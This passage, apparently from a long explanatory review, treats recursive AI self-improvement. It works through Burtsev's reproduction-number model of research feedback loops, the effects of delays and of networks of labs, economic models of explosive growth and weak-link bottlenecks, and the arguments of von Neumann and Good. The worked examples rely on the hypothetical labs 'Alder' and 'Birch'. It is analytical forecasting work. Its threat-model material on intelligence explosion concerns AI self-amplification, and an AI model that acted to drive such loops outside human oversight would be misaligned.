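The hardware branch is slower, but a better chip could help every model that Google trains on it. Even when an AI system improves a chip, though, the same improvement might have happened without it. In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, and chip designers confirmed that the change was correct. Novikov and colleagues report that other software, used later in the design process, had independently found the same saving.

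FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, could change only one short function at a time and got no benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve can change whole files, puts much more context into its prompts, and works better with stronger models. So a more capable model helped only once people had built a system that could use it.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and argues that the unit of progress is the loop, not the model. Its comparison of 22 domains suggests that a domain gets a loop when a machine can check the results, whether or not models are especially good at the work. In five of the domains, models were already competent but had no such check. Tile sizes fit this account because timing shows which rule is faster. The evidence is fairly weak because it depends on the researchers' ratings of each domain, and they accept that different ratings could remove the effect. A loop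 can also be weak even when its results are easy to check, as the 1% saving shows.

### Boundaries that are too wide or too narrow

If the system's boundary includes the whole computing industry, almost any improvement eventually feeds back into the system. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the example of gradients, which are used to adjust a network's weights and which researchers once had to work out by hand. Software that automated this made deep learning far more accessible, and deep learning now helps people write software. This is feedback, but no AI did the original work, so a boundary this wide is open to the objection Cunningham and colleagues raised against the widest definition of RSI.

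Treating the whole industry as the system can also count improvements that never help to build later AI. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. One AI system improved the production of another within the industry, but the process stops there unless Klarna's model, or something learned from it, helps to build later AI.

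The opposite error is to define the system as one model's weights. By that definition, a laboratory with no human researchers, whose models designed and trained a successor every week, would not count as recursively improving, because each model's weights stayed the same while it worked.

A useful boundary includes every step an improvement passes through from one model to the next, and treats everything else as an outside input. For the Gemini kernel, those steps include AlphaEvolve and its evaluator, the training software, the training run, and the people who decide to deploy the rule and later to give AlphaEvolve a newer Gemini. Chips are an outside input in this case, but for the TPU circuit the boundary must include the chip's design and manufacture, because the improvement reaches the next model through them.

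## When a single feedback loop amplifies itself

After defining a system's boundary, one can test whether the loop inside it amplifies itself by giving a laboratory a small head start and seeing whether that head start grows or shrinks. Burtsev expresses this test as an equation.

### A scale for capability

Burtsev measures an AI system's capability, x, by how far the cost of research has fallen since a starting date, holding fixed the set of research tasks, the standard of quality and the prices of chips and labour. x is the weighted average, across tasks, of the natural logarithm of the lowest cost at the starting date divided by the lowest cost today. If every task cost Birch $100 at the start and costs $50 now, x has gone from 0 to 0.69. Another halving, to $25, adds 0.69 again, so equal increases in x represent equal percentage savings.

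The choice of a logarithmic scale affects what counts as amplification. Suppose two copies of Birch follow the equation dS/dt = S^(1−b) with b at 0.5, where progress fizzles out, and one starts with software that is 1% better. After ten years, the copy with the head start has reached 36.06 and the other 36. The absolute gap has grown sixfold, from 0.01 to 0.06, but the percentage gap has shrunk from 1% to 0.17%, so the head start has faded on the logarithmic scale.

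Other measures of AI have the same ambiguity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale and exponentially on the more basic measure. Whether a loop amplifies therefore depends on the scale used, and here "amplifies" means that a percentage lead grows.

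### Building the equation

Without any help from AI, the model is

dx/dt = r · f(x)

Here r is the baseline research effort, which people, money and chips supply, and f(x) is how much progress a unit of effort yields at the current level of capability. As the easy discoveries run out, f falls. Frontier hardening, σ, is the rate of that fall:

σ = −d(ln f)/dx

If σ is 0.5, reducing the resources needed for research tasks by 1% leaves the next improvement about 0.5% harder to get. When σ is constant, substituting S for e^x gives the Jones equation, dS/dt = r · S^(1−σ), with σ in place of b.

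Birch's model now helps with the research. Recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which later research productivity would rise for each 1% improvement in the AI if none of the gain were lost. Some of it is lost, because part of the model's code fails review and some of its good ideas never reach a training run. Operational closure, χ, is the share that survives. If a is 1 and three quarters of the gain survives, χ is 0.75 and the gain Birch receives is χa = 0.75.

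The gain also arrives late. An improvement found in January may not be in the model that researchers use until July. With a feedback delay of τ, today's productivity depends on the capability of a moment τ earlier, and the full equation is

dx/dt = r · f(x(t)) · e^Φ, where Φ = χa · x(t−τ)

This simple form of Φ holds if gain and closure are constant. Burtsev lets both vary, and Φ is then the gain added up over the whole range of capability so far. If x was 1 half a year ago, Birch now works e^0.75 (about 2.1) times as fast as it would without AI.

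Capability, x, thus appears twice in the equation. A higher x today slows progress because the remaining problems are harder, while a higher x half a year ago speeds it up because the AI is better.

### Following a small head start

Take two copies of Birch again. They have the same staff, chips and habits, but the second is ahead by a small amount, ξ. Let v be the speed at which the first copy's x is rising. The second copy works on slightly harder problems, which lowers its speed by vσ times its present lead. It also has a slightly better AI, which raises its speed by vχa times the lead it had one delay ago. The lead therefore changes as follows:

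dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t−τ)

This approximation holds while the lead is small and over a period short enough that v, σ and χa hardly change.

On the boundary between growing and fading, the lead stays constant. It was then the same half a year ago as it is today, so the two terms cancel when σ = χa. The reproduction number compares the two:

R = χa / σ

For Birch it is 0.75 divided by 0.5, or 1.5. (In the conclusion of the paper, a misprint puts a under the line with σ, which would mean that a stronger gain weakened the loop. The derivation and the rest of the paper have it on top.)

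Burtsev's Proposition 1 states that small leads die out when R is below 1 and that some grow when it is above 1, whatever the delay. To see why, suppose that the lead grows at a steady rate λ, so that it is proportional to e^(λt). Putting this into the equation gives

λ + vσ = vχa · e^(−λτ)

As λ increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they are equal at only one real value of λ. At λ = 0, the left side is vσ and the right side is vχa. That value of λ is therefore positive if χa is larger than σ, in which case the lead grows, and negative if χa is smaller, in which case the lead fades.

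A delay often makes a system unstable in another way, by causing overcorrection. Someone adjusting a slow shower turns the tap too far, then too far back, and the temperature swings. That can't happen here, because a past lead can only add to the present one. Mathematicians call such a system positive, since quantities that start at or above zero never become negative. *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* (Briat, 2017) gives simple proofs of several known results about these systems, including that a linear positive system with a constant delay is stable if and only if the same system without the delay is stable.

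So Birch couldn't make a weak loop amplify itself by releasing models more often, or stop a strong one from doing so by releasing them less often. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) similarly considers whether the months it takes to train each new model would prevent software progress from accelerating. It tentatively concludes that retraining would make the acceleration more gradual but wouldn't block it.

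### Why research effort cancels out

The speed v multiplies both terms in the equation for the lead, so it drops out of R. If Birch gets ten times the budget, it uses up easy discoveries ten times as fast but also benefits from better AI ten times as fast, so the balance between the two doesn't change. Burtsev therefore claims that the speed of progress does not reveal whether a loop amplifies itself.

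A developer can progress quickly without a self-amplifying feedback loop. Alder doesn't use its own models in research, so its χa is zero and so is its R. Suppose its σ is 0.5 and it doubles its research effort every year. Its software then settles into a fourfold improvement each year, all of it due to the growing effort. If Alder found a trick that put it slightly ahead of schedule, half of that lead would be gone after a year, because Alder would have reached the harder problems sooner without gaining anything that made them easier.

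Nor is it necessary. Suppose Birch, with its R of 1.5 and half-year delay, has so little money that v is only 0.2, so its software improves by 22% a year. A small lead then grows by less than 5% a year and takes about 15 years to double. Birch's loop is self-amplifying, but from outside Birch would look like an ordinary laggard.

A loop that has only just passed the threshold is hard to spot even at a well-funded laboratory. When R is close to 1, the growth rate of a lead is approximately

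λ ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

If v is 2, meaning software improves sevenfold each year, and R is 1.05, then λ is about 0.03 a year. At that rate the lead would take 21 years to double, and either σ or χa would have changed long before then. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark score can't settle the matter, and that researchers need to estimate gain and hardening over several development cycles.

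### How the delay limits the speed

The delay affects how fast a lead grows, but not whether it grows. The table shows Birch with R at 1.5, σ at 0.5 and a delay of half a year.

| Speed v | Improvement in software per year | Growth rate of a lead without delay | Growth rate with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 7-fold | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 485-million-fold | 5.0 | 0.68 |
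| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.81 |

Without a delay, ten times the speed gives ten times the growth rate. With one, the growth rate levels off. When v is very large, the two terms on the right of the equation for the lead are both enormous, and they have to almost cancel. Then σξ(t) is nearly equal to χa · ξ(t−τ), which means

ξ(t) ≈ R · ξ(t−τ)

The lead multiplies by R once in each delay, however hard anyone works in between. As a continuous growth rate this is

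λ → ln(R) / τ

For Birch, the limit is ln(1.5) / 0.5, or about 0.81 a year. At that rate, the lead doubles in a little over ten months and reaches 2.25 times its original size after a year, because it grows by a factor of 1.5 in each six-month delay. Cutting the delay to three months would double the limit to 1.62 a year, while a larger budget would leave it at 0.81.

Epidemiologists use the same formula. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of mosquito-borne disease in the Netherlands, gives it as R₀ = e^(rT), where R₀ is the number of new infections each case causes, r is the epidemic's growth rate and T is the time from one infection to the next. The formula assumes that T is always the same. For an AI laboratory it gives only an upper limit, because research takes time even after the better model has arrived.

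The third row of the table suggests that the limit is far off for a laboratory like Birch, since no software improves 485-million-fold in a year. A harder frontier would bring it closer, because the limit depends on the product of v and σ. Other obstacles could also come first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory with twice the inputs can always make twice as many of the same goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Doubling the number of AI researchers might therefore raise v by much less than a factor of two.

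A fixed delay also keeps S finite on every date, although S still grows faster than exponentially. This effect is easy to miss if one looks only at small leads. With no delay, Birch's figures give a b of −0.25, and S becomes infinite after exactly four years if r is 1. With the half-year delay, and assuming x was zero until the start, S reaches only about 100 after four years and about 11,000 after six.

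*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains this in terms of "generation time", the time an improvement takes to go round the loop. Each round adds a finite amount, so reaching an infinite total by a given date would require infinitely many rounds before it. This is possible only if the rounds shorten fast enough that their lengths add up to a finite time. An explosion in the strict sense of Cunningham and colleagues would therefore need rounds that shorten this fast, as well as an R above 1. According to the essay, such shortening is very unlikely, since every step that matters for better AI seems to need some minimum amount of time.

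### Why a finite frontier ends amplification

With σ constant, Birch's loop would amplify for ever. Burtsev thinks it more realistic that any one approach to AI has a limit, X, and that progress gets harder as x approaches it. The simplest version is

f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β, which gives σ = β / (X − x)

The exponent β sets how sharply research productivity drops. If β is 2 and units are chosen so that X is 1, hardening is 2 at the start, 4 at the halfway point, 10 when a fifth of the way remains and 20 when a tenth remains. If the realised gain χa stays at 5, R changes as follows.

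| Capability x | Hardening σ | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.25 |

Amplification stops at 0.6. The stopping point is always β/χa below the limit of 1, so doubling the gain to 10 would move it to 0.8, and doubling it again would move it to 0.9. No finite gain moves it to 1. More generally, Proposition 2 shows that R must fall towards zero if hardening grows without bound as the frontier gets close and the gain does not.

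Progress continues after R drops below 1, and the loop's earlier gains remain. But each further gain now makes research harder by more than it makes the AI more helpful, so a new lead shrinks over time.

The limit applies to a particular approach, not to AI in general. Suppose x has reached 0.8, where R is 0.5, and someone invents a new kind of network that raises X from 1 to 1.5. The distance to the frontier jumps from 0.2 to 0.7, σ falls from 10 to about 2.9, and R rises to 1.75 with the same AI model in the same laboratory. A laboratory could therefore go through several bursts of amplification, separated by slower periods. Because the mathematical model takes X as given, it can't predict when such an invention will come or whether AI will make it.

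### The same condition from elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues look for self-sustaining acceleration rather than the effects of a head start. Acceleration is self-sustaining here if the percentage growth rate of software efficiency, S, rises with S. In their basic model of AI research, better software leads to more discoveries by two routes.

Software, S, affects the discovery rate by two routes. The first is direct, as in the Jones equation, and p is the elasticity of the discovery rate to S along this route. The second runs through the AI. Better software yields a more capable AI from the same chips, with an elasticity of m, and a more capable AI raises the discovery rate, with an elasticity of q. METR considers this last relationship the most uncertain in the model.

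Percentages multiply along a route and add up across routes. Say that p is 0.5, m is 1.5 and q is 0.5. If Birch's software gets 1% better, the direct route adds 0.5% to the rate of discovery. The model also becomes 1.5% more capable, which adds another 0.75%. In total, discoveries come 1.25% faster from software that is only 1% better, so the percentage growth rate has gone up. The general condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

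p + qm > 1

The product qm is the strength of what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy, and only narrow capabilities appear in the condition. The loop might therefore accelerate if Birch's model got steadily better at speeding up training runs, even if it got no better at answering its customers' legal questions.

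To compare this with the reproduction number, let x be the natural logarithm of S and set the delay to zero. Then dx/dt is the percentage growth rate of S. When S rises by 1%, the elasticities imply that this growth rate changes by p + qm − 1 percent. In Burtsev's equation, it changes by χa − σ percent. The two descriptions agree if

σ = 1 − p and χa = qm

With these substitutions, p + qm > 1 becomes χa > σ, which is equivalent to R > 1 as long as σ is positive. Birch's figures agree in both notations, with 1 − p equal to 0.5, qm equal to 0.75, and a ratio of 1.5. The earlier constant b equals σ − χa, so b is negative exactly when R exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange their condition into a ratio of the same form as R, qm / (1 − p).

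The two approaches agree because, with no delay and constant effort, a laboratory with a small head start is equivalent to the same laboratory at a slightly later time. Its lead grows if and only if the laboratory progresses faster later on, which is what economists mean here by acceleration.

The two models measure slightly different things, since Burtsev's x refers to the cost of research tasks and S to the computing power needed for training. If x always rises in fixed proportion to the logarithm of S, σ and χa change by the same factor and R is unaffected. If that proportion changes, for instance because the AI is approaching the limit of its abilities, the two conditions can give different results, and software may accelerate while the AI's abilities do not.

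The elasticities q and m describe the gains that remain after any losses, so data that pin down their product can't show whether a weak loop has a low a or a low χ. The difference matters to someone who runs a laboratory, which may need faster testing if χ is low or a better model if a is low. But a is harder to measure, because it describes a laboratory where nothing gets lost, and no such laboratory exists.

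R shows which side of the threshold a loop is on, so reading it as a measure of strength can also mislead. How quickly the effect becomes visible depends on the difference between χa and σ, because without a delay, a lead grows at v(χa − σ). A laboratory with a σ of 0.05 and a χa of 0.1 has an R of 2, higher than Birch's 1.5. But with v at 2, a lead grows at 0.1 a year there and 0.5 a year at Birch.

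### Where the condition can fail

Both conditions are local, meaning they describe a system only in its present state. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, and show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends by itself. Suppose training at Birch has two stages, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but a further tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. The second stage's share of the total falls from half to 9% and then to 1%, and the effect of further improvements on overall efficiency shrinks in the same proportion. An R above 1 at the beginning, even if measured correctly, would therefore have been a poor predictor of later growth.

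*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further, arguing that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, because faster growth in one range can make up for slow growth in another. The essay still treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but adds that very small differences matter near the threshold and measurements of AI are rough. Birch could learn very little from an estimated R of 1.1 with a margin of error of 0.3, since the true value could be above or below 1.

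The ratio also needs σ to be positive. If p were 1.1, software would accelerate even with no help from AI, but σ would be −0.1. With χa at 0.75, the formula would then give an R of −7.5, which could be misread as a very weak loop. Burtsev and Cunningham et al. both exclude this case before dividing. The sum p + qm still gives the right answer, so it is the safer form when nobody is sure how fast the frontier hardens.

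The most doubtful assumption is that effort cancels out, which it does only if r multiplies everything else in the equation and has no influence on a, χ or σ. Suppose Birch's model proposes far more experiments than its chips can run, so that χ is only 0.4 and R is 0.8. Birch then buys twice as many chips and tests twice as many of the proposals. If that doubles χ to 0.8, R rises to 1.6 and the loop becomes self-amplifying, whereas under the assumption the purchase would only have sped things up. More effort could also lower R. If the laboratory produces more code but has the same number of reviewers, a smaller share of the AI's contributions may get through.

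Burtsev concedes both points, noting that human review, experiments and secure computing can all become bottlenecks as throughput rises, and that more computing power changes the loop if it raises closure, strengthens the gain or shortens the development cycle. How much this matters depends largely on whether clever researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but the two versions of their model gave divergent results. If chips and researchers are poor substitutes for each other, R depends on how much a laboratory spends as well as on how it organises its research, so its budget can help affect whether its loop amplifies.

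## When several weak loops amplify together

A laboratory with a reproduction number below 1 gradually loses any small head start. It may regain some of that lead if other laboratories learn from its advances and it later learns from theirs. Burtsev extends the one-loop condition to such groups and finds that a group can amplify improvements even when none of its members would do so alone.

### Two laboratories that learn from each other

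Suppose Alder now uses its models for research too, and Alder and Birch each have a reproduction number of 0.7. They also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and share open-source software, so an improvement at one makes research at the other more productive. If frontier hardening is 0.5 at both, a 1% improvement in either laboratory's AI might raise research productivity by 0.35% at that laboratory and 0.25% at the other. Burtsev divides each gain by the receiving laboratory's hardening and arranges the results in a grid, or matrix.

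| | From Alder | From Birch |
|---|---|---|
| To Alder | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| To Birch | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Suppose Alder gets 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The arithmetic is simplest if both laboratories work so fast that only the feedback delay holds them back. On its own, Alder would then keep 0.7 of its head start after each delay. When the two laboratories are connected, each one's head start after each delay is 0.7 times its own previous head start plus 0.5 times the other's.

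| Delays passed | Alder if alone (%) | Alder if connected (%) | Birch if connected (%) | Connected total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.07 |

At first the connection seems to do nothing for Alder, which loses 0.3 points with or without it. But Birch has gained 0.5 points, and part of that gain returns to Alder in the next round. By the fourth round, both are further ahead than Alder was at the start.

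The total grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, which is the largest *eigenvalue* of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a pattern of head starts grows or shrinks each round when its proportions stay the same. If Alder and Birch are equally far ahead, each receives 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times its last head start. If one is ahead and the other equally far behind, the gap shrinks to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 of its size. Any other starting point is a mixture of these two patterns, so the difference between the laboratories soon becomes negligible while their common head start grows.

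Burtsev uses the largest eigenvalue as the reproduction number of the whole network. According to Proposition 3, in a network without delays, small head starts die out if this number is below 1, and the network becomes unstable if it is above 1. Constant delays shouldn't move the threshold, because the theorem on positive systems that covers a single delayed loop also covers several.

When two laboratories are each below 1, the network amplifies if the product of the two transfers exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Here the transfers give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the shortfalls give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the network amplifies. If Alder stopped publishing but kept reading Birch's papers, one transfer would be zero, and the network's number would fall to 0.7 however much Alder learned. An unequal exchange is also weaker than an equal one with the same total. Transfers of 0.9 and 0.1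 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09, so the network would only break even.

Whether a network has a self-amplifying member also depends on where one draws the members' boundaries. If Alder and Birch merged and operated as before, the new company would have a reproduction number of 1.2.

### Three ways to organise the field

Burtsev simulates three larger networks and measures the time until the first member of each reaches two markers on the capability scale. Burtsev places the marker for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 50% of the way to the limit of the current approach to AI, and the marker for artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 80%.

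| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own reproduction numbers | 1.00 for the leader, lower for the other two | All below 1 | All below 1 |
| Exchange between members | Weak | Strong | Uneven |
| Research effort, compared with a reference of 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Feedback delay (years) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Years until AGI | 10.40 | 9.75 | 8.97 |
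| Years from AGI to ASI | 6.13 | 2.82 | 4.45 |

Global competition reaches AGI first, with transfers between the leading blocs raising the network's number to about 1.15. The open ecosystem then overtakes it and reaches ASI in 12.6 years, compared with 13.4 for global competition and 16.5 for the closed laboratories.

Burtsev chose all the settings for illustration, so the years are not forecasts. The three cases also differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute the results to any one cause. The most useful comparison is between the open ecosystem and the closed laboratories. The open ecosystem has less research effort, a longer delay and no member at the threshold, all of which should slow it down, so its faster progress has to come from the exchange. But Burtsev assumed that the exchange was strong, and lists the transfer of improvements between organisations among the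 things researchers still need to measure.

### Software, chips and money

The members of a network can also be fields of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. The paper calls growth "explosive" if it is faster than exponential.

Take software research, which lets a given chip do more, and hardware research, which produces better chips. Suppose that neither field helps itself, but that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up software research by u% and a 1% improvement in software speeds up hardware research by w%. Growth is explosive if

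u × w > σ_S × σ_H

The right side is the product of the two fields' diminishing returns (their frontier hardening). Davidson and colleagues use a value of 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, where progress has historically been much easier to sustain. The product is 0.2, so spillovers of 0.5 in each direction would be enough.

AI can connect software and chip research more closely, because the same AI workers can do both. Better software lets a company run more of these workers on the chips it has, and better chips let it run more of them for the same money. Another loop runs through income, since AI workers produce goods and services, and some of the income pays for more chips to run more AI workers.

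To find out whether the combined loops are explosive, suppose AI labour grows by 1% a year while the human population stays constant. If AI does a share f_S of software research tasks, effort in software research grows by f_S percent a year. Software then settles at a growth rate of f_S/σ_S percent a year, because at that rate the added effort just offsets the increasing difficulty. Hardware settles at f_H/σ_H percent a year for the same reason.

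The money loop takes two more terms. If AI does a share f_Y of the work in ordinary production, and s is labour's share of national income, output grows by s × f_Y directly. If AI also does a share f_G of general research, meaning research outside AI software and hardware, that adds f_G/σ_G. People invest part of the extra output in machines and chips, which raise output again, and these repeated rounds multiply both amounts by 1/s. Software, hardware and the stock of chips together determine how much AI labour there is, so 1% growth in AI labour leads to more than 1% growth in AI labour if

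f_S/σ_S + f_H/σ_H + f_G/(σ_G × s) + f_Y > 1

Davidson and colleagues use 3.1 for diminishing returns in general research. With s at 0.6, the four terms are f_S, 5f_H, 0.54f_G and f_Y, where each f is the share of tasks AI does in that area. If that share is the same in every area, the terms sum to 7.54 times the share, and the sum passes 1 when AI does about 13% of tasks.

| Where AI does part of the work | Sum if AI did all of it | Share of tasks needed |
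|---|---|---|
| Research and production of every kind | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100%, and then it only breaks even |

The 13% figure hardly depends on labour's share of income, since it is the same for any value of s from a half to two thirds. It depends heavily on hardware, which contributes 5 of the 7.54. If progress in chips became five times as hard to sustain, raising σ_H to 1, the threshold everywhere would be 28%, and hardware alone would have no advantage over software.

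In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson and colleagues write that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to explode. They also find that growth speeds up well before the threshold, and has doubled by the time AI does 8% of all tasks. In their quickest example, AI does all software research and 5% of everything else, which brings the sum to about 1.33. Output then becomes infinite within six years, though the calculation leaves out bottlenecks.

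The original Alder had no loop through its research, but it could have one through money. If Alder earns more because its model is better at customers' work, such as answering legal questions, and spends the income on chips to train a better model, then skill at that work contributes to the next model's improvement. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their own model and note that they may relieve bottlenecks, since income can pay for both computing power and data.

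### Whether the loops are strong enough

Estimates of software's diminishing returns vary enough to put software research on either side of the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates from three subfields of AI, which correspond to a sum between 1.2 and 1.9 if AI did all the work. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

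Forethought considers three loops, assuming that AI has taken over the work of improving AI. In the first, AI improves software; in the second, it designs better chips; and in the third, AI and robots build more chips. For each loop, Forethought asks how many times the output doubles when the total research or other input doubles. This number, r, is equivalent to 1/σ, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

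For chip technology, Forethought starts with an r of about 5 (1/0.2). Human thinking accounts for perhaps 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers r to 3. Better chips also allow a company to train more capable models, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers it to 4 because the easiest discoveries have already been made. For chip production, Forethought argues that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so r is at least 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it above 1.

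| Loops in operation | Forethought's odds that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | About 50% |
| Chip technology | About 65% |
| Chip production | About 80% |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% |
| All three | About 90% |

When loops operate together, their r values add up, as the terms do in Davidson and colleagues' condition. Two loops with an r of 0.6 each have a combined r of 1.2, so they would accelerate together although neither would alone. Combining loops raises the odds of acceleration less than this example might suggest. If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough to accelerate alone would already be over 96%. Forethought gives a lower figure because the same facts could weaken all three, for instance if greater intelligence did little to help research.

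These odds are rough guesses, as Forethought acknowledges. Its estimate of 4 for chip technology would leave a wide margin, but it has so little confidence in that estimate that it puts the odds at 65%. The odds also exclude regulation and other human obstacles. Chan and colleagues point out that loops through hardware usually take years, so adding them makes acceleration more likely but does little to make it happen sooner.

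### Weak links

A threshold of 13% seems low, since people would still do 87% of the work. It depends on the Cobb–Douglas assumption that more of one task can always make up for less of another. If AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to the research effort, whether there are a thousand AI workers or a billion.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume instead that tasks are "weak links", so the scarcest ones limit total output. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one task can replace another. It is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case and 0.3 in their main calculations. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinite productivity in all the work software now does would raise GDP by about 2%, which is software's present share of GDP. At 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

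The effect on a feedback loop can be just as large. Say AI does 20% of hardware research tasks, which is exactly enough to reach the threshold, and AI labour then grows tenfold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, another 1% increase in AI labour would add only about 0.024% to the research effort, because the tasks people still do would limit progress. The growth in AI labour would therefore weaken the loop, reducing hardware's contribution to the sum from 1 to 0.12.

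Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the hardware example, suppose that AI and people each spread their effort evenly over their own tasks. For 1% more AI labour to keep adding 0.2%, AI would have to be doing 44% of the tasks by the time its labour had grown tenfold, 71% at a hundredfold and 89% at a thousandfold.

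The reply therefore assumes that AI will keep taking over the tasks left to people, even though these are presumably the hardest to automate, and that no essential task will stay human for good. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, about 0.5% a year. If AI can eventually do every task, growth explodes in their model too, at a date that depends on how fast machines improve. If they improve at the pace of the computer industry, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, but at the pace of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links have gone.

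The two sides thus disagree mainly about how fast and how completely AI will take over tasks. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, concede that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will slow progress.

It also matters where the weak links are. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring a house and running a kindergarten. These tasks limit what the economy can produce, and so they limit the loop that runs through money, but a laboratory can improve its software without them. The two cases can't be separated in their model, because new ideas come from the same output as everything else, so research has the same bottlenecks as the rest of the economy.

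*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the weak-links idea to AI research alone, with the number of chips and researchers fixed. Software progress lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and it lets the same chips do more work on tasks that AI already does. An explosion needs both effects, because the tasks left to people soon limit progress if AI becomes more efficient without taking on a larger share. If AI does take on more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same chips are only divided among more tasks.

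For each effect, Tadepalli estimates a return that has to exceed 1. The return for AI's share of tasks is 3.45, based largely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and the return for efficiency is 1.07. Both uncertainty ranges extend below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. On these figures, AI is probably taking over research tasks fast enough that the weak-links objection doesn't hold within software research. It is less certain that the supply of AI labour grows fast enough. But the model doesn't cover the computing power needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips could still be a weak link.

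### Changing the connections

If Alder and Birch both became more secretive and the transfers between them fell from 0.5 to 0.2, their network's reproduction number would fall from 1.2 to 0.9. The network would stop amplifying improvements, although both laboratories would have the same models, staff and chips as before. Testing the models would not reveal the change, and neither would estimating each laboratory's own reproduction number, which would still be 0.7.

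A new connection can have the opposite effect. Suppose AI does all the software research in an economy and nothing else, so that Davidson and colleagues' sum is 1. Companies then give the same AI 5% of the hardware research. If weak links don't limit progress, the sum rises to 1.25 and growth becomes explosive without the AI improving first. But the AI must be good enough to do that 5%, and a less capable model might not be.

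## How far capability level decides the matter

Every task in a research loop requires some minimum ability. The view that capability decides the matter goes further, holding that one overall level of ability separates systems that can keep improving from those that cannot. If so, testing the AI alone would show when self-amplifying improvement begins. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1940s, and later writers have defended it for quite different reasons.

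### A critical size for machines that build machines

Von Neumann observed that a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, while living things have offspring as complex as themselves and have become more complex over many generations. He concluded that an automaton (a machine that runs by itself) can build only simpler automata if it has fewer than some minimum number of parts. Above that minimum, he wrote in a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton building others that can do more than it can.

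By complexity von Neumann meant "the potentiality to do things", so his threshold seems to be one of ability, but it also depends heavily on how the parts are arranged. His design for a self-reproducing machine has three components and a tape. Component A builds whatever a tape describes, out of loose parts. B copies tapes without interpreting them, and C controls the order of events. The machine's own tape describes A, B and C. First C has B make two copies of the tape. Then A reads one copy and builds a new A, B and C. Finally C attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can now do the same. If the tape also describes a fourth component, D, the offspring inherit it, and a random change to that part of the tape can give them a new ability that they pass on.

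A machine with as many parts as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine but no tape would not reproduce. Size matters here because a machine needs a certain number of parts to contain the arrangement that allows reproduction. Von Neumann's threshold is therefore the minimum size of a particular structure, and a machine can exceed it and still be unable to reproduce.

### Good's argument, step by step

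Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
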